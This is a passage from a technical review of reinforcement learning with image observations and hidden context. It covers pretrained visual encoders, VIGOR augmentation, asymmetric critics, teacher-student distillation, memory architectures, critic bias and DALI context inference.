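Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced DreamerV3's image encoder with DINOv2 or CLIP, two large networks pretrained on ordinary pictures. They tried each network frozen, with the last quarter of its layers tuned, and fully tuned, and compared these versions with DreamerV3's usual encoder, trained from scratch. The two simulated tasks were picking up household objects with a robot arm and driving on a motorway, and each agent had three training runs.

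When only the objects and their positions were new, scores fell by an average of just 4.7%, and the baseline did better than the pretrained encoders. Training had already included many objects and positions. The results were very different when the researchers changed something that had stayed constant throughout training:

- **A darker table.** The baseline's score fell by 106%, which put it below a random policy. The arm tended to turn its camera away from the table. Fully tuned encoders failed in the same way. The partly tuned DINOv2 agent lost 28%.
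- **Bad weather on the motorway.** The baseline lost 79% of its score in moderately bad conditions and 87% in severe ones, such as fog at night. The frozen DINOv2 agent lost 6% and 33%. Fully tuned encoders coped with the moderate conditions but collapsed in the severe ones.

Partial tuning gave the best score under the hardest conditions in three of the four combinations of network and task. The exception was DINOv2 in the driving task, where the frozen version did better.

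The pretrained networks were larger than the baseline encoder and received sharper images, which could explain part of their advantage. But the fully tuned versions, which were the same size and received the same images, still failed on the darker table. They had lost what they learned in pretraining. When Jones and colleagues tested how well each encoder could still classify ordinary photographs after tuning, the fully tuned ones did very badly. Across encoders, this accuracy correlated at 0.92 with the score in the hardest driving conditions and at 0.86 with the score on the darker table. These correlations come from the averages of only a few encoders, so their exact values mean little.

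Pretraining did not make the agents learn faster. Jones and colleagues tested visual changes and new object positions under the same physics, and they did not include an agent trained on state features. An unfamiliar pole length in CartPole, like the darker table, falls outside the training data. DINOv2 has presumably processed pictures of long, thin objects, so it might cope better with a new pole length than an encoder trained from scratch, but Jones and colleagues did not test this kind of change.

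### VIGOR

Augmentation alters the training images in ways that should not affect the right action, such as changing the background. When an agent with a world model sees an unfamiliar image, its encoder produces an unusual latent state. The model predicts the next state from that one, and each later state from the previous prediction, so the error can grow at every step.

Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, designed a training method for this situation. The agent trains only on plain scenes, and the method works on short recorded sequences of images and actions:

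1. It shifts every image by a few pixels. This is the weak alteration.
2. In a random half of the sequences, it also blends the first image with an unrelated photograph. This is the strong alteration.
3. The encoder turns the first image of each sequence into a latent state, and the world model predicts the following latent states from the recorded actions.
4. The latent consistency loss compares each prediction with the encoding of the image that actually came next, with only the weak alteration applied.
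5. A second loss compares the encodings of the same image under the strong and the weak alteration, and pulls the first towards the second.

For one step, the latent consistency loss is

‖d(zₜ, aₜ) − zʷₜ₊₁‖²

Here d is the world model's prediction, zₜ the current latent state (which may come from a strongly altered image), aₜ the action, and zʷₜ₊₁ the encoding of the weakly altered next image. Training treats the target zʷₜ₊₁ as fixed, so the loss moves the prediction towards it.

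Suppose the first image shows a cart and pole blended with a photograph of a forest. The world model has to predict the same next state as it would without the forest. The forest carries no information about that state, so the loss is lowest when the encoder ignores it. The second loss works directly on the distance between representations, which Lyu and colleagues called the most critical factor in their bound.

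Park and colleagues tested the method on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, including CartPole swing-up, and on four robot-arm tasks from Robosuite, with ten training runs per agent. The table gives average returns in test scenes with new colours, backgrounds, lighting or camera positions. SRM, a model-free method that also alters its training images, was the best of the earlier methods.

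| Agent | Control Suite | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 599.1 | 40.2 |
| TD-MPC2 with VIGOR | 777.6 | 131.8 |
| DreamerV3 | 635.3 | 64.3 |
| DreamerV3 with VIGOR | 767.8 | 98.1 |
| SRM | 752.0 | 91.8 |

VIGOR improved both world-model agents considerably, but its lead over SRM is much less certain. On the Control Suite the lead was only 3.4%, and on CartPole swing-up the two scored almost the same (746.0 and 745.7). On Robosuite the TD-MPC2 version led by 43.6% on the ordinary mean but by 16.2% on the interquartile mean, so a good part of the lead came from a minority of very high scores.

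The researchers removed parts of VIGOR and reran the tests on two tasks from each set. The percentages compare each version with the full method.

| Version | Control Suite | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| Strong alteration only, on every sequence | 48% | 62% |
| Weak alteration only | 83% | 47% |
| Without the latent consistency loss | 89% | 46% |
| Without the second loss | 93% | 88% |

Strongly altering every image made the agent perform worse on the Control Suite than weak alterations alone. The robot-arm tests had more severe visual changes, and the agent needed the strong alterations and the latent consistency loss much more there. Two other kinds of strong alteration also gave good results in place of the photographs, so the method does not depend on using photographs.

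These tests covered only visual shift. Park and colleagues report that generalising to rotated camera viewpoints remained difficult, and they leave changes in dynamics to future work. None of the agents they compared learned from state features.

Blending in photographs would probably not solve the pole-length problem, because the pole keeps its length in every altered image. A designer could instead redraw the pole at random lengths and keep the same target. The encoder would then learn to treat poles of different lengths alike, as CartPole's state features already do. In a task where length matters more, this would be harmful, because training would penalise different predictions for poles that move differently.

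### A critic that receives the true state

The true state is always available in a simulator, so designers can use it in training even if the finished agent will have only a camera. Actor-critic algorithms make this easy because the critic serves only to train the actor. In *asymmetric* actor-critic methods, the critic receives the true state and the actor receives the image. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) introduced the idea and reported much better performance, including on real robots.

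*Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) analyses a simple version, in which the critic's estimate V(s) depends on the state alone. After each action, the algorithm computes

δₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ) + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If δₜ is positive, the action turned out better than the critic expected, and training makes the actor more likely to repeat it. An accurate critic gives the actor's encoder a clearer signal to learn from. But the encoder still trains on the same images, so the method doesn't prepare it for unfamiliar ones.

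The 2021 paper also points out that the tasks in the original experiments were effectively fully observable, because each image showed the whole workspace with nothing in the way.

### A student that copies a state-based teacher

In teacher-student distillation, a teacher first learns the task from the true state by reinforcement learning, and a student then learns to choose the same actions from images. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, the student learns from recordings of the teacher, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In DAgger, the student acts, each state it reaches is labelled with the action the teacher would take there, and the student trains on those labels.

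Mu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Should We Prefer State-to-Visual DAgger Over Visual Reinforcement Learning?*, compared DAgger with an asymmetric actor-critic on 16 tasks, from swinging up a double pendulum to hammering a nail with a robot hand. They called a task easy if an agent with state features could learn it within four million steps. DAgger did much better on the hard tasks and about as well, or slightly worse, on the easy ones. Its results also varied less between runs, and it generally took less time to train because its first stage needs no images.

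Mu and colleagues include learning curves for the state-based teachers, so theirs is one of the few studies with a state-feature reference. On the hard tasks, the teachers learned well, while agents trained from images by reinforcement learning did poorly, even with a critic that received the state. Part of the gap between images and state features therefore exists before conditions change, and copying a teacher can reduce it. Mu and colleagues did not test either method under a visual or dynamics shift.

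### When the teacher never needs to look

Copying a teacher can fail when the teacher knows something that the student would have to find out. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in either of two closed boxes. A robot earns 10 points for opening the box with the ball and nothing for opening the other, and the episode ends when it opens either one. It can also peek inside first, which loses it 1 point and shows it where the ball is without changing the boxes.

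The teacher's state features include the ball's location, so the teacher opens the correct box without peeking. The student receives the same image of two closed boxes every time, but the teacher opens the left box in half of the examples and the right box in the rest.

| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Teacher with the true state | 10 |
| Student that peeks, then opens the right box | 9 |
| Student that copies how often the teacher goes left or right | 5 |
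| Student that copies the teacher's average movement | 0 |

The last row applies if the action is a direction of movement and the student minimises squared error. Its error is then lowest when it moves halfway between "left" and "right", where there is no box. DAgger does not help, because the teacher would show the student which box to open if it happened to peek, but would never recommend peeking.

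An agent that learns from reward can learn that peeking is worthwhile, but a critic that receives only the state can prevent this. Peeking doesn't change the ball or boxes, so V(s) stays the same. With γ = 1, peeking gives δ = −1 + V(s) − V(s) = −1. If the agent mostly guesses, V(s) is about 5 and a guess has an average δ of about zero, so training discourages peeking. The critic also needs the agent's observations as input. It can then learn that the expected return is 5 before a peek and 10 afterwards, once the agent has learned to use what it sees. Peeking now gives δ = −1 + 10 − 5 = 4.

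Recent robotics work tries to avoid the problem by limiting the information the teacher receives. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that exact imitation may be impossible if the teacher relies on a fact that the student can't infer from its past observations. The student then needs more sensors, or a different behaviour that works without that fact. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), on robots that cross difficult terrain, describes teachers whose actors receive almost only information that the student could infer. Most of the additional information goes to the critic. Zisselman and colleagues' peg experiment applied the same principle by blindfolding the human operators.

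Other methods keep the well-informed teacher but vary how much the student depends on it. *FOCUS* (2026) trains one actor with the true state and another with a colour and depth camera, and uses their disagreement to decide which collects the next experience. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) applies a similar idea to driving, using an ensemble to estimate uncertainty and a schedule to adapt the teacher's guidance. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) lists several earlier combinations, including one that shifts between imitation and reinforcement learning during training.

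### Copying or reinforcement learning?

An image can leave some doubt about the state even when the agent doesn't need to act to gather information. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) found in *To Distill or Decide?* that copying an expert that sees the true state works well in this situation if the environment is predictable, and less well if it is random.

They trained agents on three simulated walking and running tasks (a two-legged walker, a dog and a humanoid), usually with the last three frames as input. Without randomness in the dynamics, DAgger reached the best final score on all three tasks and took less time than reinforcement learning from images. Behaviour cloning kept up only on the walker. They then added random noise to the motor commands of the humanoid and the dog. As the noise increased, reinforcement learning overtook DAgger. Using more frames sometimes helped reinforcement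 learning but not DAgger.

Their theory suggests why. Suppose an image identifies the state correctly except with a small probability δ, when it may be misleading. If the dynamics are deterministic, earlier images help to settle the doubt, because each earlier state determines the present one. With the total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the student's loss is then at most of the order of

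δ + 2H√S (8δ)^(L/2)

where H is the number of steps, S the number of states and L the number of frames. If δ is 1%, each additional frame divides the second term by about 3.5. The bound is loose, though. With 100 states and 100 steps, the second term is still above 1 with six frames, which tells us nothing, and falls to 0.08 with eight. It can't explain why three frames were enough in the experiments.

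If the dynamics are random, earlier images give less information about the current state. If each state is unrelated to the last, they give none, and a student that misreads one image in 100 has a 63% chance of misreading at least one in 100 steps, however many frames it has. The teacher's actions don't account for this risk, because the teacher never misreads the state. An agent trained with reinforcement learning can account for it, for instance by choosing an action that is acceptable in both of the states an image might show.

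Song and colleagues also found that, at a noise level of 0.2, students did better with teachers trained at higher noise levels than with teachers trained at 0.2. The improvement was large for the humanoid and small for the dog. They suggest that a teacher used to noise acts similarly in similar states, so the student loses less when it confuses those states. The benefit disappeared when the task had no noise.

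Each student was tested at the noise level it was trained on, so these experiments did not measure generalisation to new dynamics. They also did not include visual shift or tasks that require the agent to gather information. The teachers learned from the true state, but the researchers did not test them under unfamiliar conditions.

Distillation could still help with unfamiliar contexts if the teacher generalises well. In CartPole, the simulator could draw poles longer and shorter than those in the feature-trained agent's training range, and that agent could teach a student to handle them without any more reinforcement learning. The student would then have trained on those lengths, but it might still fail on others. In Ball-in-Cup, the feature-trained agents did not generalise well, so a student would mostly learn to copy their failures.

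## Does memory make up for what the image hides?

Memory makes up for part of what the image hides. Recurrent agents usually do much better than memoryless ones when an image leaves out positions or velocities, but in many tasks they still score well below agents that see everything. One unfamiliar image can also affect a recurrent agent's memory long afterwards. Memory alone is unlikely to solve the pole-length problem in CartPole, because the image-trained DreamerV3 agent failed despite having a recurrent memory.

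### What a history contains

In a POMDP, the full history of observations and actions is a Markov state, because the agent has no other information that could improve its predictions. A policy that uses the whole history can therefore do as well as any policy without direct access to the hidden state.

In CartPole, two images give a rough velocity, and changes in velocity reveal the physics. When the pole is nearly upright and turning slowly, the simulator's equations reduce to

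angular acceleration ≈ (gθ − F/M) / (1.24 l)

Here g is gravity, θ the lean in radians, F the push (10 or −10), M the combined mass of 1.1, and l the pole length (0.5 by default). If the agent pushes once in each direction at about the same lean, the difference between the two accelerations depends on l but not on g, so it gives the pole length. Once the pole length is known, the sum of the accelerations gives gravity.

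Estimating gravity is easy with exact velocities and much harder with images. At a lean of 0.1 radians (about six degrees), normal gravity changes the angular velocity by only about 0.03 radians per second in one step. In the earlier illustration, rounding positions to the nearest half pixel gave a velocity error of 0.36 over one step, more than ten times as large. An image-trained agent therefore needs many more frames to estimate gravity, although the CartPole results suggest that it can balance the pole without a good estimate.

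### What each kind of memory can keep

Like a frame stack, a transformer takes a window of past steps as input, but the window is usually much longer, and the transformer learns how much weight to give each step in the current decision. Some versions extend the window by storing the network's internal results from earlier steps.

A recurrent network has no fixed window, but each new input can overwrite part of its memory. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common design, updates each number in its memory as follows:

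hₜ = (1 − uₜ) hₜ₋₁ + uₜ h̃ₜ

The network computes a candidate value h̃ₜ from the new input and the old memory, and a gate uₜ between 0 and 1 sets the fraction of the old value that the candidate replaces. If the gate stays at 0.05, less than 1% of the original value survives 100 steps, compared with about 90% if it stays at 0.001.

How much memory a task needs depends on when the information appears. A few frames are enough to estimate velocity. Gravity affects the motion throughout the episode, so any long enough stretch of recent frames contains evidence of it. But if the agent sees a map only at the start, a fixed window of recent frames will eventually no longer include it.

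### Twin tasks with the same kind of image

Comparing image-trained agents with feature-trained ones changes both the information in the input and its form. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) keep the form fixed in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*. POPGym Arcade is a set of ten small games, each with a fully observable and a partially observable version that share the same rules, actions and image format. The full history is almost always enough to reconstruct what the partially observable version hides.

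The experiments compared agents with seven kinds of memory and agents with none, using five seeds and mainly PQN, a form of Q-learning. The table gives average scores, out of a maximum of 1, on the easiest setting of five games, first with full and then with partial observation. The LRU (linear recurrent unit) is a recurrent network whose linear memory update makes it fast to train.

| Game | What the twin hides | No memory | LRU | Transformer |
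|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | the ball's velocity, and the ball itself while it falls | 0.86 → −0.01 | 0.77 → 0.49 | −0.58 → −0.67 |
| CartPole | the cart and pole, after the first image | 0.99 → 0.86 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.99 → 0.97 |
| Skittles | each falling block, half of the time | 0.84 → 0.41 | 0.83 → 0.52 | 0.81 → 0.27 |
| Navigator | the treasure and explosives, after the first image | 0.88 → −0.20 | 0.91 → 0.44 | 0.81 → 0.12 |
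| BattleShip | the results of earlier shots | 0.70 → 0.20 | 0.69 → 0.67 | 0.20 → 0.13 |

Unlike the usual partially observable CartPole, this one hides the positions and shows the velocities as arrows in the image. The agent has to work out the positions by adding up the movements since the start. The LRU does this very well, scoring 0.95 on the hardest setting with the cart and pole hidden, compared with 0.31 for the agent without memory.

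Breakout is closer to the case of ordinary images. In the full version, a tail behind the ball shows its speed and direction. The twin removes the tail and hides the ball whenever it moves down. These changes lowered the memoryless agent's score by 0.87, and the LRU recovered 0.50 of that.

A short window would in principle be enough for Breakout, but the transformer did very badly even in the full version, so its problem was learning the game. In Navigator, five human players averaged 0.94 in both versions on the easiest setting. The first image therefore contains enough information to play well, but the agents did not make full use of it.

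Adding memory can also make an agent worse at a game that hides nothing. Wang and colleagues separate this cost from the effect of hidden state with two measures:

- *observability gap*: the memory agent's score with full observation minus its score with partial observation
- *memory bias*: the memory agent's score with full observation minus the memoryless agent's score with full observation.

For the LRU in Breakout, the observability gap was 0.28 and the memory bias was −0.09. Every kind of memory had a negative bias when averaged over all the games. In Tetris, for example, the memoryless agent scored −0.23 on the easiest full version, while every agent with memory scored about −0.99.

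Two kinds of memory can reach almost the same score in different ways. With partial observation, two recurrent designs, the gated delta network and the MinGRU, averaged 0.469 and 0.471. The gated delta network's observability gap was 0.090 smaller, but its memory bias was 0.091 worse. It apparently recovered the hidden state better but was harder to train. In tests on two games, a larger memory vector tended to reduce the observability gap, while too many layers worsened the bias.

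### Old images keep affecting decisions

In a fully observable game, the current image contains everything the agent needs, so earlier images should not affect its estimate of future reward. Wang and colleagues measured how much a small change to each past image would change that estimate. They found that images from the first two-thirds of an episode substantially influenced the estimate in every game, even though the network had a direct path that bypassed the memory, and they called this effect *value smearing*.

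Smearing isn't necessarily harmful while an episode looks familiar, because old and new images often contain the same information. To see what happens when an episode looks unfamiliar, the researchers altered recorded episodes and checked how the agent's preferences changed. In CartPole, adding noise to one image could still change the LRU agent's preferred action 50 or even 100 steps later.

That result could have come from the image encoder, which had never processed such an image. In another test, they shuffled the first few observations of an episode without altering the images. The agents' preferences changed again, and this time only memory could be responsible. This happened with both the transformer and the LRU.

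These tests show examples of changed preferences but do not measure how much reward an agent would lose. They also cover noise and shuffling, not new physics. Still, they suggest one way an unfamiliar pole length could cause problems. Unlike a single noisy frame, a pole of the wrong length appears in every frame, so the encoder's mistakes would keep entering the memory.

All of these agents were model-free. Wang and colleagues suggest that learning to predict the next state, as a world model does, might prevent smearing, but they did not test this. The pole-length failure occurred in DreamerV3, which learns a world model, so we don't know whether smearing contributed to it.

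### When a recurrent agent wins for other reasons

A recurrent agent can beat a memoryless one without recovering any hidden state. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo et al., 2025) demonstrated this with simulated walking robots. With 30 seeds per agent, recurrent agents given only positions or only velocities did better more often than not than memoryless agents given the full state, including on the Ant and Walker robots with positions only.

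The recurrent agents had less information about the state, so that information can't explain this result. The type of network must have helped in some other way. If a benchmark had compared only recurrent and memoryless agents on the masked inputs, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from memory.

Other training choices matter too. On Walker, when the agent observed only velocities, wider networks consistently scored higher. In a maze task, running more copies of the environment in parallel generally helped, even with the same total amount of experience.

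Tao and colleagues therefore propose that a task should be *memory improvable*, meaning that an agent scores higher when it receives more information about the state, with everything else roughly equal. Their benchmark, POBAX, contains tasks that meet this condition. For two of the walking tasks, they gave the full-state agent a recurrent network as well, to make the comparison fairer.

POBAX also directly compares images with state features in two tasks, Ant and a running robot called HalfCheetah. Agents received either the state features or one 32×32-pixel image per step. The researchers tested three kinds of memory on the images: an ordinary recurrent network, a recurrent network with an extra training objective, and a transformer. All three did better than the image-trained agent without memory but worse than the agent with state features.

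Memory closed part of the gap between images and features. The experiment does not show whether the rest came from velocities and limbs that stayed hidden or from the difficulty of reading images. The feature-trained agent had no recurrent network, and the remaining gap might have been larger with one. Both kinds of agent faced the same physics throughout, so the comparison does not measure generalisation.

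### Memory when the dynamics change

Jeen and colleagues tested memory under new dynamics, using state features rather than images. After training on recordings without rewards, their agents also had to perform a new task without further learning, given a small set of examples labelled with that task's rewards.

The method they built on, called forward-backward representations, uses two networks. The backward network B turns a state into a vector, and the agent describes the new task by averaging these vectors, weighted by reward:

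z = E[R(s) B(s)]

The forward network F predicts where each action leads in the long run, and the agent picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z)ᵀz. If B receives incomplete observations, the agent may infer the wrong task, which Jeen and colleagues call *task misidentification*. If F and the policy receive them, the agent may know the task but misjudge its current state, which is *state misidentification*. To address both problems, they put a memory in front of each network.

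The first tests used three simulated robots with noisy features, or with features that dropped out completely on 20% of steps. In five of the six settings, the original method scored less than half as much as an agent with the true state. Adding a GRU that read the last 32 steps brought the four-legged robot close to the full-state score. A stack of four observations and actions did about as well on Walker but worse than no memory on Cheetah.

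To test how the agents handled new dynamics, Jeen and colleagues trained them with the robots' mass and joint damping at 0.5 and 1.5 times their normal values. They then tested the agents at 1.0 times (interpolation) and 2.0 times (extrapolation). The memoryless agent matched the full-state reference in two of the three interpolation tests but fell short in every extrapolation test. In all six tests, the GRU agent matched or outperformed every other agent that lacked the full state. Its advantage was largest in extrapolation on Cheetah and the four-legged robot, where it scored slightly above the reference.

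The GRU can score above the reference without having recovered more than the full state. The reference agent learned from recordings made at twice the normal mass and damping, which Jeen and colleagues think covered fewer situations. The GRU also does better than the memoryless agent, and that comparison avoids this problem.

Stacking lowered scores in five of the six dynamics tests. Four steps may be too few to reveal a robot's mass, while the larger input is still harder to learn from. Memory type also mattered in a test on Walker with missing features, where a transformer and a state-space model (another kind of sequence network) both did worse than the GRU. When either one served as both the forward and the backward network, training collapsed. The researchers gave all three memories the same size, and matching them differently might have changed the ranking.

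These results show that memory can help outside the training range when the input is a list of features. They don't show whether it would help as much with images, where the encoder may misrepresent the observations that the memory depends on.

### A good policy that learning does not find

An agent may do poorly under partial observability because the best policy available to it is poor, or because learning fails to find that policy. Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, measures both effects in a task simple enough to solve exactly.

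The agent observes a number v and tries to keep it near zero by pushing it up or down. A hidden number z also pushes v. Over time t, they change as follows:

dv = (z + u) dt

dz = (−γz − cv) dt + σ dW

Here u is the agent's push, γ is the rate at which z fades, c is the strength of v's effect on z, and σ dW is random noise. The agent acts 20 times per unit of time and receives a penalty of v² + u², so it should keep v small without pushing too hard. Its policy is u = −kv, where the gain k sets how hard it pushes.

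| Controller | Gain k | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal, using a Kalman filter to estimate z | – | 0.199 |
| Best policy that uses only the current v | 1.65 | 0.220 |
| Where one-step learning comes to rest | 24.8 | 0.296 |

The best memoryless policy has a cost only 10.4% above the ideal, but learning settles at a cost 35% above that policy's, or 49% above the ideal.

The cause is a bias in the critic, which estimates future cost from v alone. Its estimate has the form θv² plus a constant. This is the correct form for the problem, so the critic could represent the true answer. With one-step learning, it arrives at

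θ = h(1 + k²) / (1 − βr²)

where h is the time between actions, β the discount per step, and r the correlation between one observation and the next. At the best gain, r is about 0.9957 and θ comes out at 16.7. The true value is 1.11.

The correlation is so high because z keeps pushing v away from zero while the agent pulls it back. The two nearly cancel over a single step, so v hardly moves. The correlation falls to about 0.6 after 20 steps, but one-step learning in effect assumes that it shrinks by the same factor at every step, which would leave it at 0.92. The critic therefore overestimates how long any deviation will last and how large a penalty it will bring. The actor responds by pushing harder, until the penalty for pushing outweighs the exaggerated penalty for the deviation.

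### Looking further ahead

The bias nearly disappears if the learner relies on real costs for longer before it uses the critic's estimate. The setting λ controls how long. At λ = 0, the learner uses the critic after one step, and as λ approaches 1, it relies increasingly on real costs. Gözel calculated where learning should settle for different values of λ, then trained PPO agents on the same task for 10 million steps. Some agents received only the current v, and others received its last 32 values. The PPO figures are medians of five runs.

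| λ | Approximate look-ahead, in steps | Predicted cost | PPO, current value only | PPO, last 32 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.296 | – | – |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.292 | 0.318 | 0.317 |
| 0.984 | 54 | 0.270 | – | – |
| 0.99 | 80 | 0.223 | 0.234 | 0.227 |
| 0.999 | 286 | 0.220 | – | – |

Changing λ from 0.9 to 0.99 removed most of the excess cost with either input. Adding 31 past values made almost no difference, although they contained enough information to estimate z. No agent beat the best memoryless policy, so the agents with a longer history apparently never learned to use it.

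However, the evidence that memory does not help is narrow. Gözel tested only stacked observations, not recurrent networks. With an earlier version of the PPO code and shorter training, agents given stacked observations did reach the best memoryless cost at λ = 0.9. The two versions differed in several ways, and it is not known why their results differed.

Another possible explanation was that the agents had stopped exploring too early. Before running the test, Gözel predicted that agents with a fixed amount of exploration would keep the good policy at λ = 0.9. None of the five did, while four of five kept it at λ = 0.99. In three of the five failures, the gain rose and then fell to roughly zero, which the theory does not explain.

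### How far the solvable case reaches

The exact formulas apply to the average update in a task with one observed number, a linear policy and quadratic costs. They give the point where learning should stop but not how long it takes to get there. In six runs of the simple algorithm, all started at the best gain, the gain had risen to only 4.8 after 1.2 million steps, far from the predicted 24.8.

The best λ also depends on the task. At λ = 0.97, the predicted excess cost is 29.6% with the default hidden variable but only 3.9% if that variable fades twice as fast. As a rough rule, the look-ahead must last about two to three times as long as the hidden variable's influence. This rule gives little guidance for a context such as gravity, which never fades during an episode.

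The mechanism could appear in any agent whose critic receives incomplete observations and relies heavily on its own estimates. One method in POBAX uses a related idea, training two critics with different values of λ and penalising the difference between them, because they should agree when nothing is hidden. Giving the critic the true state eliminates the bias in Gözel's model, which is another argument for the asymmetric critics described earlier. DreamerV3's critic receives the recurrent memory instead of a single frame, so its bias should be smaller if the memory has captured the hidden state.

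A biased critic would mainly explain why an agent learns a task poorly. Gözel trained and tested the agents under the same conditions, and a policy made worse by critic bias should already score lower inside the training range. In CartPole, image-trained and feature-trained agents both scored 1.000 in that range, so critic bias is unlikely to explain much of the gap on unfamiliar pole lengths. It is a more plausible explanation for tasks where the image-trained agent is already behind during training, such as Walker after only 100,000 steps.

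## Can an agent infer the hidden context from its own experience?

An agent can infer useful information about a hidden context from a short stretch of its own experience. In unfamiliar contexts, an agent that does this sometimes outperforms one given the true values. Röder and colleagues' method, DALI, nearly doubled the image-trained agent's extrapolation score in Ball-in-Cup. It also raised the feature-trained agent's score, so the image-trained agent still scored lower.

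### Giving the world model the true context

Prasanna and colleagues started with the easier case of an agent that knows the context. Their contextual RSSM is labelled "context throughout" in the earlier tables. The table lists the inputs to each part of DreamerV3, where c is the context.

| Part of the agent | Hidden context | Context appended to the observation | Contextual RSSM |
|---|---|---|---|
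| Memory hₜ | hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁ | hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁ | hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, c |
| Prior for zₜ | hₜ | hₜ | hₜ |
| Encoder for zₜ | hₜ, oₜ | hₜ, oₜ, c | hₜ, oₜ |
| Reconstruction, reward, continuation | hₜ, zₜ | hₜ, zₜ | hₜ, zₜ, c |
| Actor and critic | hₜ, zₜ | hₜ, zₜ | hₜ, zₜ, c |

The two ways of supplying the context differ most during imagined rollouts. These contain no observations, so an agent that gets the context appended to its observations has to carry it in hₜ and zₜ for all 15 steps, whereas the contextual RSSM receives c at every step.

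A known context can also help an agent estimate other hidden quantities. Prasanna and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot on rough ground, whose speed depends on its motor torque, its load and the friction of the surface. If the robot knows its load, it can work out the friction from its speed.

In the redrawing test described earlier, the contextual RSSM drew poles of unfamiliar length more accurately than the model with the length appended. Prasanna and colleagues attribute the difference to the stochastic latent state zₜ, which consists of 32 variables that each take one of 32 values. An appended length has to pass through these discrete values, which in training only had to represent lengths from 0.35 to 0.75. In the contextual RSSM, the network that draws the image receives the length as an ordinary number.

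Both models had the image as well as the true length, so that test could not separate the effects of the two sources. Prasanna and colleagues therefore ran another test, in which they encoded an image of one pole and supplied the length of a different one. The contextual RSSM's drawing followed the supplied length more closely, which they take as a sign that its latent state does not store a second copy of the length.

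### Earlier models that infer the context

DreamerV3 can infer some of the context without help when it trains across many contexts. But *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that DreamerV3 struggled on new tasks from the training distribution when tasks called for very different behaviour. It did better when the best policies were similar, for example when only a robot's mass or the friction changed. The agents in that study learned from fixed recordings, which may have added to the difficulty.

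An older approach gives the job to a separate network, called a context encoder. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2020), in *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained one to turn the last K states and actions into a context vector e. Two models then used e. The forward model f predicted the next state, and the backward model b predicted the previous one. Training minimised

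−(1/M) Σᵢ [log f(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, e) + β log b(sᵢ | sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ, e)]

where the sum covers the next M steps and β weights the backward predictions. Because the same e has to serve for all M steps, it should capture properties that last, such as mass. Lee and colleagues added the backward model to stop e from specialising too much in the forward dynamics of the training contexts.

The method was tested only on state features, with five runs per task. On HalfCheetah, it raised the return of a strong existing method from 2,020 to 7,087 in contexts moderately outside the training range. Return in the training contexts also rose, from 4,347 to 8,264, so part of the improvement came from learning the original task better. The agent also generalised better, keeping 86% of its training return in the new contexts, compared with 46% before. The gains were much smaller in CartPole.

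A separate encoder also worked better than giving the history directly to the dynamics model. When Lee and colleagues gave a basic model the past transitions as extra inputs, its return on HalfCheetah fell from 1,027 to 761. With their context encoder, the same basic model reached 1,556.

*Context is Everything* (Evans, Thankaraj and Pinto, 2022) calls a similar approach "implicit identification", because the model extracts a useful description of the environment without access to the true parameters. A robot that picks up an unfamiliar object may detect that something has changed but not whether it is the mass, the friction or the size.

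### How DALI works

DALI adds a context encoder to DreamerV3. Röder and colleagues argue that DreamerV3's memory has too much to store, because the current state, the context and random noise all share the same limited space. A separate encoder frees the memory to track the state.

The encoder is a small transformer. At each step it receives the last K observations and actions, along with the current observation, and produces eight numbers, written here as ĉₜ:

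ĉₜ = g(oₜ₋ₖ, …, oₜ, aₜ₋ₖ, …, aₜ₋₁)

These eight numbers have no units, and none of them has to equal gravity or string length. Until K steps of an episode have passed, zeros fill the missing places. The whole addition increases the agent's size from 15.7 to 16.5 million parameters.

**The forward-prediction loss** trains the encoder together with a small network f that predicts the next observation:

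L_FD = E‖oₜ₊₁ − f(oₜ, aₜ, ĉₜ)‖²

The network f receives only one observation and one action directly. If gravity affects what happens next, f can make better predictions when ĉₜ carries information about gravity.

With images, though, ĉₜ probably has to encode velocity as well, because a single image does not show it. In CartPole, a pole turning at 0.5 radians per second moves 0.01 radians in one step. At a lean of 0.1 radians, normal gravity changes the pole's angle over that step by at most 0.0006 radians. When an encoder is trained on one-step predictions from images, encoding velocity therefore reduces the prediction error far more than encoding gravity does, and the encoder has only eight numbers for both.

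**The cross-modal loss** is the extra training objective mentioned in the earlier tables. It links ĉₜ to the world model's stochastic latent state through two learned matrices, W₁ and W₂:

L_cross = E‖zₜ − W₁ĉₜ‖² + E‖ĉₜ − W₂zₜ‖²

The loss penalises an encoder that produces the same ĉₜ every time, because the first term would stay large even if the second fell to zero. Röder and colleagues leave hₜ out of this loss because hₜ stores details of the particular episode. But zₜ also changes from step to step, so the loss leads ĉₜ to encode information about both the current state and the fixed context.

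The encoder learns only from these losses, and reward does not affect it directly. During training, DALI updates the world model, then the context encoder, then the policy. Within an imagined rollout, the inferred context keeps its starting value.

DALI can use ĉₜ in either of the two ways an agent can use the true context. In *shallow integration*, only the encoder for zₜ receives it. In *deep integration*, it goes to the memory, to the networks that predict observations, reward and continuation, and to the actor and critic. Röder and colleagues report only shallow integration for Ball-in-Cup and Walker, where it consistently worked well. They suggest that it limits the harm from a poor estimate because the estimate reaches the memory only indirectly. On Quadruped, however, the best version used deep integration and the cross-modal loss, scoring 0.389 compared with 0.326 for shallow integration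 without that loss.

### What the theorem proves

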